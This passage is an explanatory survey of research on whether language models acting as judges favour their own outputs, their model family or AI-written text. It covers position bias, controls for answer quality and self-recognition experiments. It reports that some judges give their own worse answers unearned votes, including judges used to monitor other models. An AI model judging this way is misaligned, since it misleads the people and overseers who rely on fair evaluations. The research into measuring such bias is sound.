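# Self-preference and pro-AI bias in language model judgments

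## Language models as judges, and the ways a judge can be partial

Researchers have reported two kinds of partiality in language models acting as judges, self-preference and pro-AI bias. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. Pro-AI bias is a looser term for favouring AI-written text or AI systems themselves. Both are relevant to the hope that a machine might decide more impartially than a human official because it has no money or relatives of its own.

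Albania's government expressed that hope in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella minister for public tenders. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) says its announced task was to assess each bid independently and objectively. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes Rama's recommendation that "she has no personal interests, she has no cousins". The case has tested very little so far. The German broadcaster DW found no evidence that Diella decides anything, and a year after the appointment the agency that built it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The wider argument about giving AI authority intensified in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic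 vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some staff of the AI company Anthropic expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases people should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it is "absurd" to suggest he does, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

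### What a model judge does

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. If a user gives it an essay and asks for a mark out of ten, it continues the text with a mark. A model judge is a language model asked to score, rank or choose between texts, people or options. The technical literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM means large language model.

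Judging takes two main forms. In the first, the judge scores one item at a time. A typical prompt, printed in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), gives the model a good reference answer and instructs it to act as an "objective and impartial" expert and give a score from 1 to 10, with 1 or 2 reserved for answers that are irrelevant, harmful or substantially wrong. In the second, pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two items or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that scoring items separately requires fewer judgments but can miss small differences, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors.

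Most of the known uses lie inside the AI industry:

- Model judges grade other models in benchmarks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this the dominant way of evaluating language models, and tested 21 judges from nine providers, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- Companies use them to check the output of their own AI products. Norman and colleagues point to hundreds of documented deployments, and cite the delivery company DoorDash.
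- Developers use their verdicts in training. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists the routes: a judge's ranking can pick the best of several drafts, or serve as the reward that shapes the next model.
- They also help to build safety filters and to monitor other models, two uses that Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, single out as exposed to self-preference.

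Language models also choose on a person's behalf, as when someone asks an assistant which of two products to buy or which paper to cite. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) built their experiments in *AI–AI bias* around such requests. The consequences of a biased verdict vary widely between these uses. On a leaderboard it misranks a product, while in training it can pass the judge's preferences on to the next model.

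### Position bias and the two-order test

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose the option shown first, or second, regardless of its content. Researchers have to deal with this cruder fault before they can measure favour towards an author. Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of nearly equal quality. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75.0% of the time, but much of this was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, the figure fell to 11.2%.

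Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate was from one half. The distance was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges in the study. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, because one that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

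Judges can also favour the second option. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared texts from a collection called SummEval and gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs when their order changed. It chose the second position both times in 794 of those pairs, and the first position both times in one. Yet the same model was nearly balanced, at 0.041, in the MT-Bench test of Norman and colleagues. The two studies count differently, but low bias on one task is evidently weak evidence of low bias on another. Scoring items one at a time doesn't remove order effects either, because the order of the criteria in the marking scheme can change the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared rankings under a fixed order of criteria with rankings under a balanced one, and even for its least biased judge the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38% of cases.

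The standard remedy for position bias is to show the judge every pair twice, as (A, B) and as (B, A). Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Laurito and colleagues kept all the choices and averaged over the two orders. Averaging stops position bias from helping either side, but it does not recover the information lost when the judge chooses by position.

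Take a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time out of habit. In the remaining 20% of cases it attends to the texts, and there it picks the AI-written one 90% of the time. Because each text stands first equally often, the habitual choices split evenly and give the AI text 40 points out of 100. The attentive choices add 90% of 20, or 18 points. The total is 58%, which looks like a mild leaning. In general, if *h* is the share of choices that habit settles and *p* is the preference in the rest, then

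observed rate = *h*/2 + (1 − *h*) × *p*.

An observed 58% could therefore equally come from a judge with no position habit and a slight preference or from one with a strong habit and a strong preference. The real cases Laurito and colleagues report are milder than their example. The most affected judge in their product test, a Llama model from Meta, chose the first item in 73% of trials. Under the formula's assumptions, position habit determined about 46% of its choices, and a true preference of 80% would have been measured as 66%.

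Correcting every result upwards by this formula would be a mistake, however, because the formula assumes that the judge would have shown the same preference in the cases it decided by habit. Those cases are probably the close ones, since *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the two options are similar in quality. The 90% in the example is therefore best read as an upper limit.

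### Five kinds of partiality

Suppose a foundation asks a model judge which of two applications should get its only grant. The research plans are equally good, and the foundation shows the judge the applications in both orders. The judge could still be partial in five ways, each based on a different distinction between the applications.

One applicant may have had the judging model draft their application, with nothing in the text to indicate it. If the judge favours that application, this is self-preference.

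A judge shows same-family preference when it favours a draft from a different model by the same developer, or from one that shares the judge's training line. An early sign appeared in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which presented the Arena-Hard benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the default judge. GPT models ranked slightly higher there than in human rankings, and Claude models ranked lower. Adding a Google model as a second judge reduced the gap.

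A judge may also favour an application because a model wrote it, whichever model that was. If all models show this preference, it is a shared taste. AI–AI bias, which Laurito and colleagues studied in experiments, is how much more often a model chooses options described in AI-written prose than human judges do. An own-model premium is a judge's preference for its own drafts beyond what shared taste would predict.

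In the fourth case, the text makes no difference. The foundation adds a note telling the judge that it wrote one of the applications. This authorship label may be true or false. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested such labels by attaching the words "your own selection" both to work the judge had produced and to work it had not. A judge could respond to the label even if it can't recognise its own writing, and it could also favour its own writing when there is no label.

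Finally, people may have written both applications without help, and neither is labelled, but one asks for money to run an AI system and the other asks for a human researcher's salary. Here AI is the subject or the recipient of the decision. Favouring the AI application would come closest to what people ordinarily fear from a partial official, which is in-group partiality, the favouring of members of one's own group because they belong to it. It is a separate question whether this would serve the judge's own interests.

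These cases overlap, which has caused much of the confusion in the literature. An application drafted by the judging model also comes from its model family and is AI-written. If the judge picks it over one that a person wrote, the choice could reflect self-preference, same-family preference or shared taste. To isolate self-preference, a researcher has to compare the judge's draft with one from an unrelated model. To isolate the effect of a label, the researcher has to change the label without changing the text.

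### Preference is not yet bias

We assumed that the foundation's two applications were equally good. Real outputs seldom are, so a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Zheng and colleagues gave judges' preference for their own outputs its first widely used name, "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared how often each model won under model judges and under human ones. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine whether the bias existed. Later work has not always been as cautious. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, reports self-enhancement bias because judges gave their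 own outputs higher average scores, but higher scores could also mean that those outputs were better.

A judge that scores its own work above other models' work may not be biased, because its work could be better. In an example from Chae and colleagues, ten models each picked sets of ingredients for a story, and then all ten scored every set on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and the other models' sets 3.79, the widest gap of any judge. But nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's sets among the best.

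Roytburg and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let *S* be the average probability that a judge votes for its own output, and let *W* be the share of comparisons in which its output really is the better one. The bias is *S* − *W*. It consists of two errors that pull in opposite directions:

bias = (1 − *W*) × *u* − *W* × (1 − *m*),

where *u* is the rate at which the judge votes for its own output when that output is worse, and *m* is the rate at which it votes for its own output when that output is better. The votes that *u* measures are unearned self-preference. Suppose the judge wrote the better application in 70 of 100 pairs, recognises this 90% of the time, and votes for itself in 40% of the 30 pairs it should lose. It then votes for itself 63 + 12 = 75 times. The overall bias is a modest 5 points, even though the judge awards itself two in every five contests that it ought to lose.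 For a rival applicant with the better proposal, the 40% is the figure that counts.

### Where the standard of quality comes from

Computing any of these quantities requires *W*, and *W* requires a reference verdict, which is an independent judgment of which output is better. Researchers obtain this verdict from checkable answers, human raters or uninvolved models.

Checkable answers give the firmest basis for measuring a judge's partiality. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on mathematics and programming, they compared final answers with known solutions and ran the code. But a grant application, a job candidate or a complaint between neighbours has no answer key, and impartiality matters most in such decisions. A model that judges algebra fairly may not do so when the decision depends on taste.

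Human raters can assess nearly anything, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. The expert raters in Zheng and colleagues' study, mostly graduate students, agreed with one another 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. When shown a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Laurito and colleagues treat human choices as a rough upper limit on how much real quality the AI-written text could be signalling. This is reasonable, but they had only 13 raters, six for each kind of text, and describe the result as preliminary.

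The choice between these two standards changes the findings. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and on JudgeBench, which records correctness. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench and between 0.271 and 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

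Verdicts from uninvolved models are a cheap substitute for ground truth about which answer is better. In one of the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, three models from different developers voted on each pair of answers, and the majority verdict was treated as correct. This works tolerably when both answers come from AI systems, since a shared preference for model-written prose should help both about equally, but it fails when a person wrote one of them. Laurito and colleagues found that models from several developers preferred AI-written descriptions, so a panel of such models would record that preference as a difference in quality, and a judge with the same preference would appear unbiased.

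## Whether models overrate their own outputs

The simplest measure of self-preference is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own output. It is easy to measure because it requires no reference verdict, and much of the early evidence for the bias rested on win rates or similar raw scores. Researchers then added controls, first for the quality of the outputs and later for the competence of the judge, and most of the measured effect disappeared. The remaining effect varies widely between judges, and some appear to rate their own outputs too low.

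### What a win rate leaves out

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight recent models 620 medical questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, while the small model Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. The panel as a whole also ranked Opus first, by a wide margin, and Qwen last, so the difference in win rates doesn't by itself show that Opus is more partial to its own answers.

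To separate quality from partiality, Ansari and colleagues compared how different models ranked the same answer. They took the average rank that the seven other models gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it, so a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight models had positive results, with an average of 1.22 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers 0.32 places higher than the other judges did, even though it lost most of its contests in its own rankings. Opus's result was 0.97, which is close to the maximum possible because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

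Raw scores can mislead too. Each judge also scored the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same series as Sol, gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them. But it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than the others did, so it apparently marks answers strictly in general, but its own less strictly.

This comparison still has no reference verdict to check the judgments against. It shows that a model and the rest of the panel disagree about the model's own answers, and the panel could be wrong. A blind review by physicians might show which is right, but it is incomplete.

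### Earned and unearned self-preference

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can tell whether a judge is right to prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used three such tasks: MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and MBPP+ (short programming exercises). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from very small models to GPT-4o, and saw every pair in both orders. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so a judge's vote for its own answer was justified only if that answer was the correct one.

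Models that solved more problems voted for themselves more often, but they were also better judges, so much of the apparent bias in strong models was correct judgment. The correlation between a model's accuracy in solving problems and in judging them ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the task. On MATH500, about 97% of the largest Qwen model's self-votes and 95% of a large Llama model's were earned. On the other two tasks, their figures were between 81% and 89%.

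These percentages can be high even for a biased judge. Suppose a judge has the correct answer in 95 of 100 pairs and votes for itself every time without reading the other answer. Then 95% of its self-votes are correct, and its bias can be detected only in the five pairs it should have lost. Chen and colleagues examined such pairs and found that Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, although its overall rates of voting for itself were 55% and 52%. On these two tasks, stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to vote for their own answer.

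In the formula of Roytburg and colleagues, a judge can offset such unearned votes by failing to recognise its own better work. If it writes the better output in 70% of pairs, votes for itself in 90% of those and votes for itself in half of the rest, the bias is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the judge improves and writes the better output in 90% of pairs, with the same voting habits, the bias becomes 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, even though it still votes for itself in half of the pairs where its output is worse. An overall bias near zero is therefore no evidence that the judge is fair to opponents who deserved to win, and Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on the unearned rate.

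### Comparison with other models' mistakes

Even an unearned vote may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A judge that got a question wrong may not understand it well enough to mark anyone's answer. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half of the time without any partiality. Roytburg and colleagues therefore tested how each judge treats another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their procedure runs as follows:

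1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is wrong, or worse, and an opponent's answer is right, or better.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also lost to this opponent on this question. Keep the opponent's answer as it was.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute. If several substitutes are available, take the average.
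5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

If a judge backs its own wrong answer with probability 0.60 and the wrong answers substituted for it with probability 0.45, only the 0.15 difference counts as self-preference. The remaining 0.45 is the judge's ordinary error rate on questions of this difficulty.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the procedure to repeats of four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues. Another was from *Beyond the Surface*, in which Chen, Wang and colleagues used "gold judgments" as a stand-in for the true quality of open-ended answers. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the level set by the substitutes. About half of the tests were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one.

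The 10.4% is an average in which negative results offset positive ones, so it is not the share that each judge retains. On MATH500, for example, the average reduction was 98.8%, yet Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 20 points. The results for individual judges, in the table below, are more informative. The table's third column is the difference between the other two.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) | Cases |
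|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |
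| GPT-3.5, CNN news summaries | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM news summaries | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 | 173 |

The two large models with a clear bias on MMLU also backed other models' wrong answers more than 40% of the time, so about two thirds of their raw rate was ordinary error rather than self-preference. The remaining bias is still substantial, since these judges backed the correct answer about 20 points less often when the competing wrong answer was their own. Controlling for ordinary error also changes which judges look worst. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower raw rates, at 25.8%, but the largest excess, at 10.3 points.

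GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave more support to other models' inferior summaries than to their own. This is surprising because Panickssery and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of summaries to link self-preference with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But the negative figures do not prove that the GPT models undervalue their own writing. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and a narrow loss counts the same as a bad one. If the other models' summaries mostly lost narrowly, an impartial judge would also support them more often.

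The same weakness could instead produce a false excess. A strong model's wrong answers are probably more convincing than a weak model's, and several of the largest excesses belong to strong models. Roytburg and colleagues tried to rule this out by admitting only substitutes from models of similar accuracy. In a separate check, they admitted only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This second check is also relevant to another explanation, that a judge votes for its answer because it still holds the mistaken belief that produced it. If so, the judge should support the same answer from any other model. Both checks gave results consistent with the main one, but with more statistical uncertainty. The samples for the strongest judges were already small because such models make few mistakes.

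On open-ended tasks, the reference verdicts also came from uninvolved language models, which may share a taste with one of the judges.

### Judges that rate their own work too low

Another way to control for quality is to compare only equally good outputs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 everyday tasks. Two models outside the test, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, and the researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation.

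This figure needs a baseline, because judges differ in how often position bias makes their verdicts inconsistent. Yang and colleagues obtained one by having the same judge compare two answers from other models that matched its own answer in quality. They designated one answer in advance and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had a bias close to zero.

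Seven of the 20 models should be left out of this count because they failed a test of judging ability. Yang and colleagues required each judge to identify the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and to be right 80% of the time. Four of the seven did little better than chance. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, three stayed within that margin, and four favoured others by more than 0.08, so negative bias also occurs in competent judges.

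The weak point is the claim that the answers were equally good. When the two scoring models marked the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defined equality. Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 answers, mostly hard cases, by quality, and the groups agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Random errors of this size would have little effect on the measured bias, but systematic errors could shift it in either direction. For example, if the scoring models overrate Claude's answers, the answers they treat as equal to Claude's are better, and Claude would show a negative bias for correctly choosing them.

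### Human ratings as the standard

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as their standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then rated all of the answers. The researchers fitted a regression, a statistical model that in outline has the form

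judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bonus + family bonus.

The self-bonus applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family bonus only when a model from the same family did. The method measures leniency separately, so it doesn't count general generosity as a preference for the judge's own or its family's answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give an illustration that leaves out leniency and the family bonus. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bonus of 0.25 marks an answer that has a human score of 0.5. It gives the answer 0.65 if the answer is its own, and 0.40 if it is someone else's.

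GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bonuses. Two older Claude models had self-bonuses close to zero, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. But the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about the same amount, so the choice of judge could reverse their order.

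The human ratings contain errors that can affect the result. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, averaged only 0.28. Raters agreed outright 81% of the time, but mainly because most answers received similar marks. If the human scores miss real differences in quality, the regression can attribute those differences to the self-bonus, making strong models look more biased toward their own outputs than they are. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they found much the same pattern when they replaced the human scores with scores from models of other families.

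### Yes-or-no criteria

Self-preference might be expected to vanish if the judge has no room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubrics, lists of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. On IFEval the criteria are simple instructions such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench they are tests that a piece of code must pass. A program can check both. For each of 12 judges, Pombal and colleagues looked at the criteria that an answer had failed and computed

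ratio = (rate at which the judge passes its own failures) / (rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, most judges were significantly above 1, and GPT-5 reached 20. GPT-5's ratio was so large partly because its verdicts were correct 97% of the time, which made the denominator, its error rate on other models' code, very small. For example, error rates of 10% on its own code and 0.5% on other models' code would give a ratio of 20. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges were above 1, but only two results were statistically significant.

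Models that program well tend to fail only on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the outputs into four groups by how often the 12 judges marked them correctly, and recomputed the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to zero in the easiest. The ratio for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, fell from 6 overall to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups.

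Sorting by difficulty is a weaker control than the substitution that Roytburg and colleagues used. If GPT-5 misreads what a programming problem asks for, its code and its verdict on that code will both contain the misreading. It would then pass its own failing code more often than other models' failing code without favouring itself in any ordinary sense. Sorting by difficulty does not remove this effect, but a comparison with other models' code that rests on the same misreading would.

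Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, which grades medical advice against physicians' criteria that leave more to judgment. They used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher than its general leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher. The Llama models showed no such tendency. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about factual accuracy.

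### Accepting a correction

A model that overrates its own work might also reject corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using the IFEval instructions. A model wrote a draft, and a program confirmed that the draft broke an instruction and that a small edit would fix it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with its draft still in view. A model from another family was given the same choice in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

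Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, models rejected 15.3% of valid edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of valid edits to drafts by others. The difference of −5.1 percentage points suggests that models are more willing to accept corrections to their own work, but its 95% confidence interval, from −12.9 to +2.7, includes zero. Guey and Bougault conclude that self-preference is weak or absent in this setting, and that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

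The main source of doubt is the choice of outsiders. Authors from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, whereas outsiders rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on which models served as outsiders for a given author. A group of outsiders that rejects unusually many edits makes the authors look open to correction. To remove this effect, every other family would have to judge every draft. The test also excludes frontier models, which break so few of these instructions that there would have been little to correct.

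### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the method, as the same model can get different results in different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest negative bias of the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested, but Pombal and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.98 for it on IFEval, which means no bias, and 1.78 on LiveCodeBench. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) reports that, when judging whether a step in a proof about computer code matched a reference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted steps from its own family 9.6 percentage points more often than steps from other families. Results for Llama-3.3-70B also vary. Yang and colleagues measured a bias of −0.151, while Roytburg and colleagues measured +23.3 points on MMLU and −3.8 on MATH500.

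Claude's positive results come from tasks where the judge has to find an error in the output, and its negative result comes from everyday requests where both answers are acceptable. Shared misunderstandings would explain the positive results, because a model will struggle to find a mistake it has just made, but they can't explain the negative one. Neither model's results fit the idea that self-preference is a single trait that a model has to a fixed degree.

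Self-preference also depends on the form of the question. Pombal and colleagues had the same judges assess the same IFEval answers in several ways, and self-preference was much stronger when a judge chose between its own answer and another model's than when it checked criteria one by one. This helps to reconcile the null result of Guey and Bougault with the other findings, since their models had no competing answer to compare with their own. Leaderboards built on pairwise comparison therefore use the format most prone to the bias.

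Other differences come from the models, since judges tested with the same method in the same study still differ. In Ansari and colleagues' ranking test, the effect ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. In the study of proof steps, Gemini 3 Flash favoured its own family by 7.7 points, while the figure for GPT-5 mini was −0.8. Even two versions of one model can differ. Yang and colleagues measured +0.024 for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and +0.226 for its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2. A result for one version is a poor guide to the next, so anyone who replaces a benchmark's judge with a newer release would need to test the new one.

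Studies disagree on whether larger or more capable models overrate their own outputs more. Chen, Wei and colleagues found more unearned self-preference in stronger models, and in Roytburg and colleagues' results, the excess self-preference of Qwen models grows with size on most tasks. But Yang and colleagues, whose sample included many more developers, found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. The trend may hold only within families of similarly trained models.

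Several studies cannot distinguish a judge's preference for its own outputs from a preference for those of models in the same family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than outside judges did and their family's two answers 1.27 places higher, but one of those two answers was always the judge's own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the effects and found same-family preference among the GPT and Claude models, but not among Llama and Mistral models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates same-family preference by never asking judges to score their own outputs.

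Some well-controlled tests do not find a bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts human ratings and the other judges' shared opinion, and reports no significant preference in any of three model families. Chae and colleagues found that apparent self-preference in blind judging disappeared after they controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between items. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, describes the effect in the literature since 2024 as real but small and uneven. "Small" describes the averages better than it describes individual judges, some of which still show an excess of about 20 points under the strictest control so far.

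That control has been tried mainly on older models, such as Qwen2.5 and GPT-4. The largest recent figure, 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a test that compares judges with one another, without an independent assessment of the answers. If physicians agreed with Sol about its own answers, most of that gap would reflect the quality of the answers rather than self-preference.

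## Why a model may favour text like its own

In most of the tests described so far, nobody told the judge which output was its own. A judge that favours its own output anyway must be responding to something in the text. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Recognition: the judge identifies the text as its own and favours it for that reason.
- Familiarity: the judge favours text that it finds easy to predict, and its own text is usually easy for it to predict.
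- Shared training: training taught the judge both to write in a certain way and to reward that way of writing, so it also favours other models with similar training.

Whether the judge wrote the text matters only on the recognition account. On the other two accounts, self-preference is a by-product, and the judge would favour another author's text just as much if it were written in the same way.

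### Training a model to recognise itself

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of other models or people. The term doesn't imply that the model has any concept of itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether this ability causes self-preference. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small model Llama 2 7B on summaries of news articles. Each model saw its own summary beside one from another source and was asked, on separate occasions, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

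The researchers then used fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples with known answers, to change how well the models recognised their own text. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries with more than 90% accuracy. The training covered only authorship, but the models' judgments of quality changed as well. The better a fine-tuned version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on one collection of news articles showed the same effect when tested on the other.

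This is better evidence than a correlation across ready-made models, because Panickssery and colleagues altered the models' ability to recognise their own text and the preference changed. They also tested two other explanations. The first was that fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, which would justify a stronger preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries written before the training. The second was that any fine-tuning might raise self-preference. To check this, they trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels. The self-preference of these versions was still about what their recognition ability would predict.

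The experiment still doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning changes much of a model at once, so something else may have changed along with recognition. Both questions also showed the model two summaries and asked for "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to pick its own summary in answer to one question may do the same for the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully validate the causal claim and that they did not control for the true quality of the summaries. Roytburg and colleagues later criticised early tests of self-preference for this omission.

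A newer experiment separates recognition from actual authorship. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim another model's text as their own, and found that they then ranked that model's answers higher. After the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B was trained to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, it ranked Qwen's answers to everyday requests an average of 1.14 places higher. After Qwen was trained to claim text by a larger GPT-OSS model, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

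St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognise their own text. In the most effective condition, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before and Qwen 0.45 places higher, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions. The shift was largest when the training exercise most resembled the judging task, which would be expected if a habit of choosing carried over from one to the other. Training a model to claim a text as its own can therefore make it favour that text, but the results don't settle whether recognition is the cause.

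### Whether ordinary judges recognise their own text

Recognition can explain self-preference in ordinary judges only if they can recognise their own text without special training. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues tested this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), using a version of the security questions that banks ask. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were meant to help them identify themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

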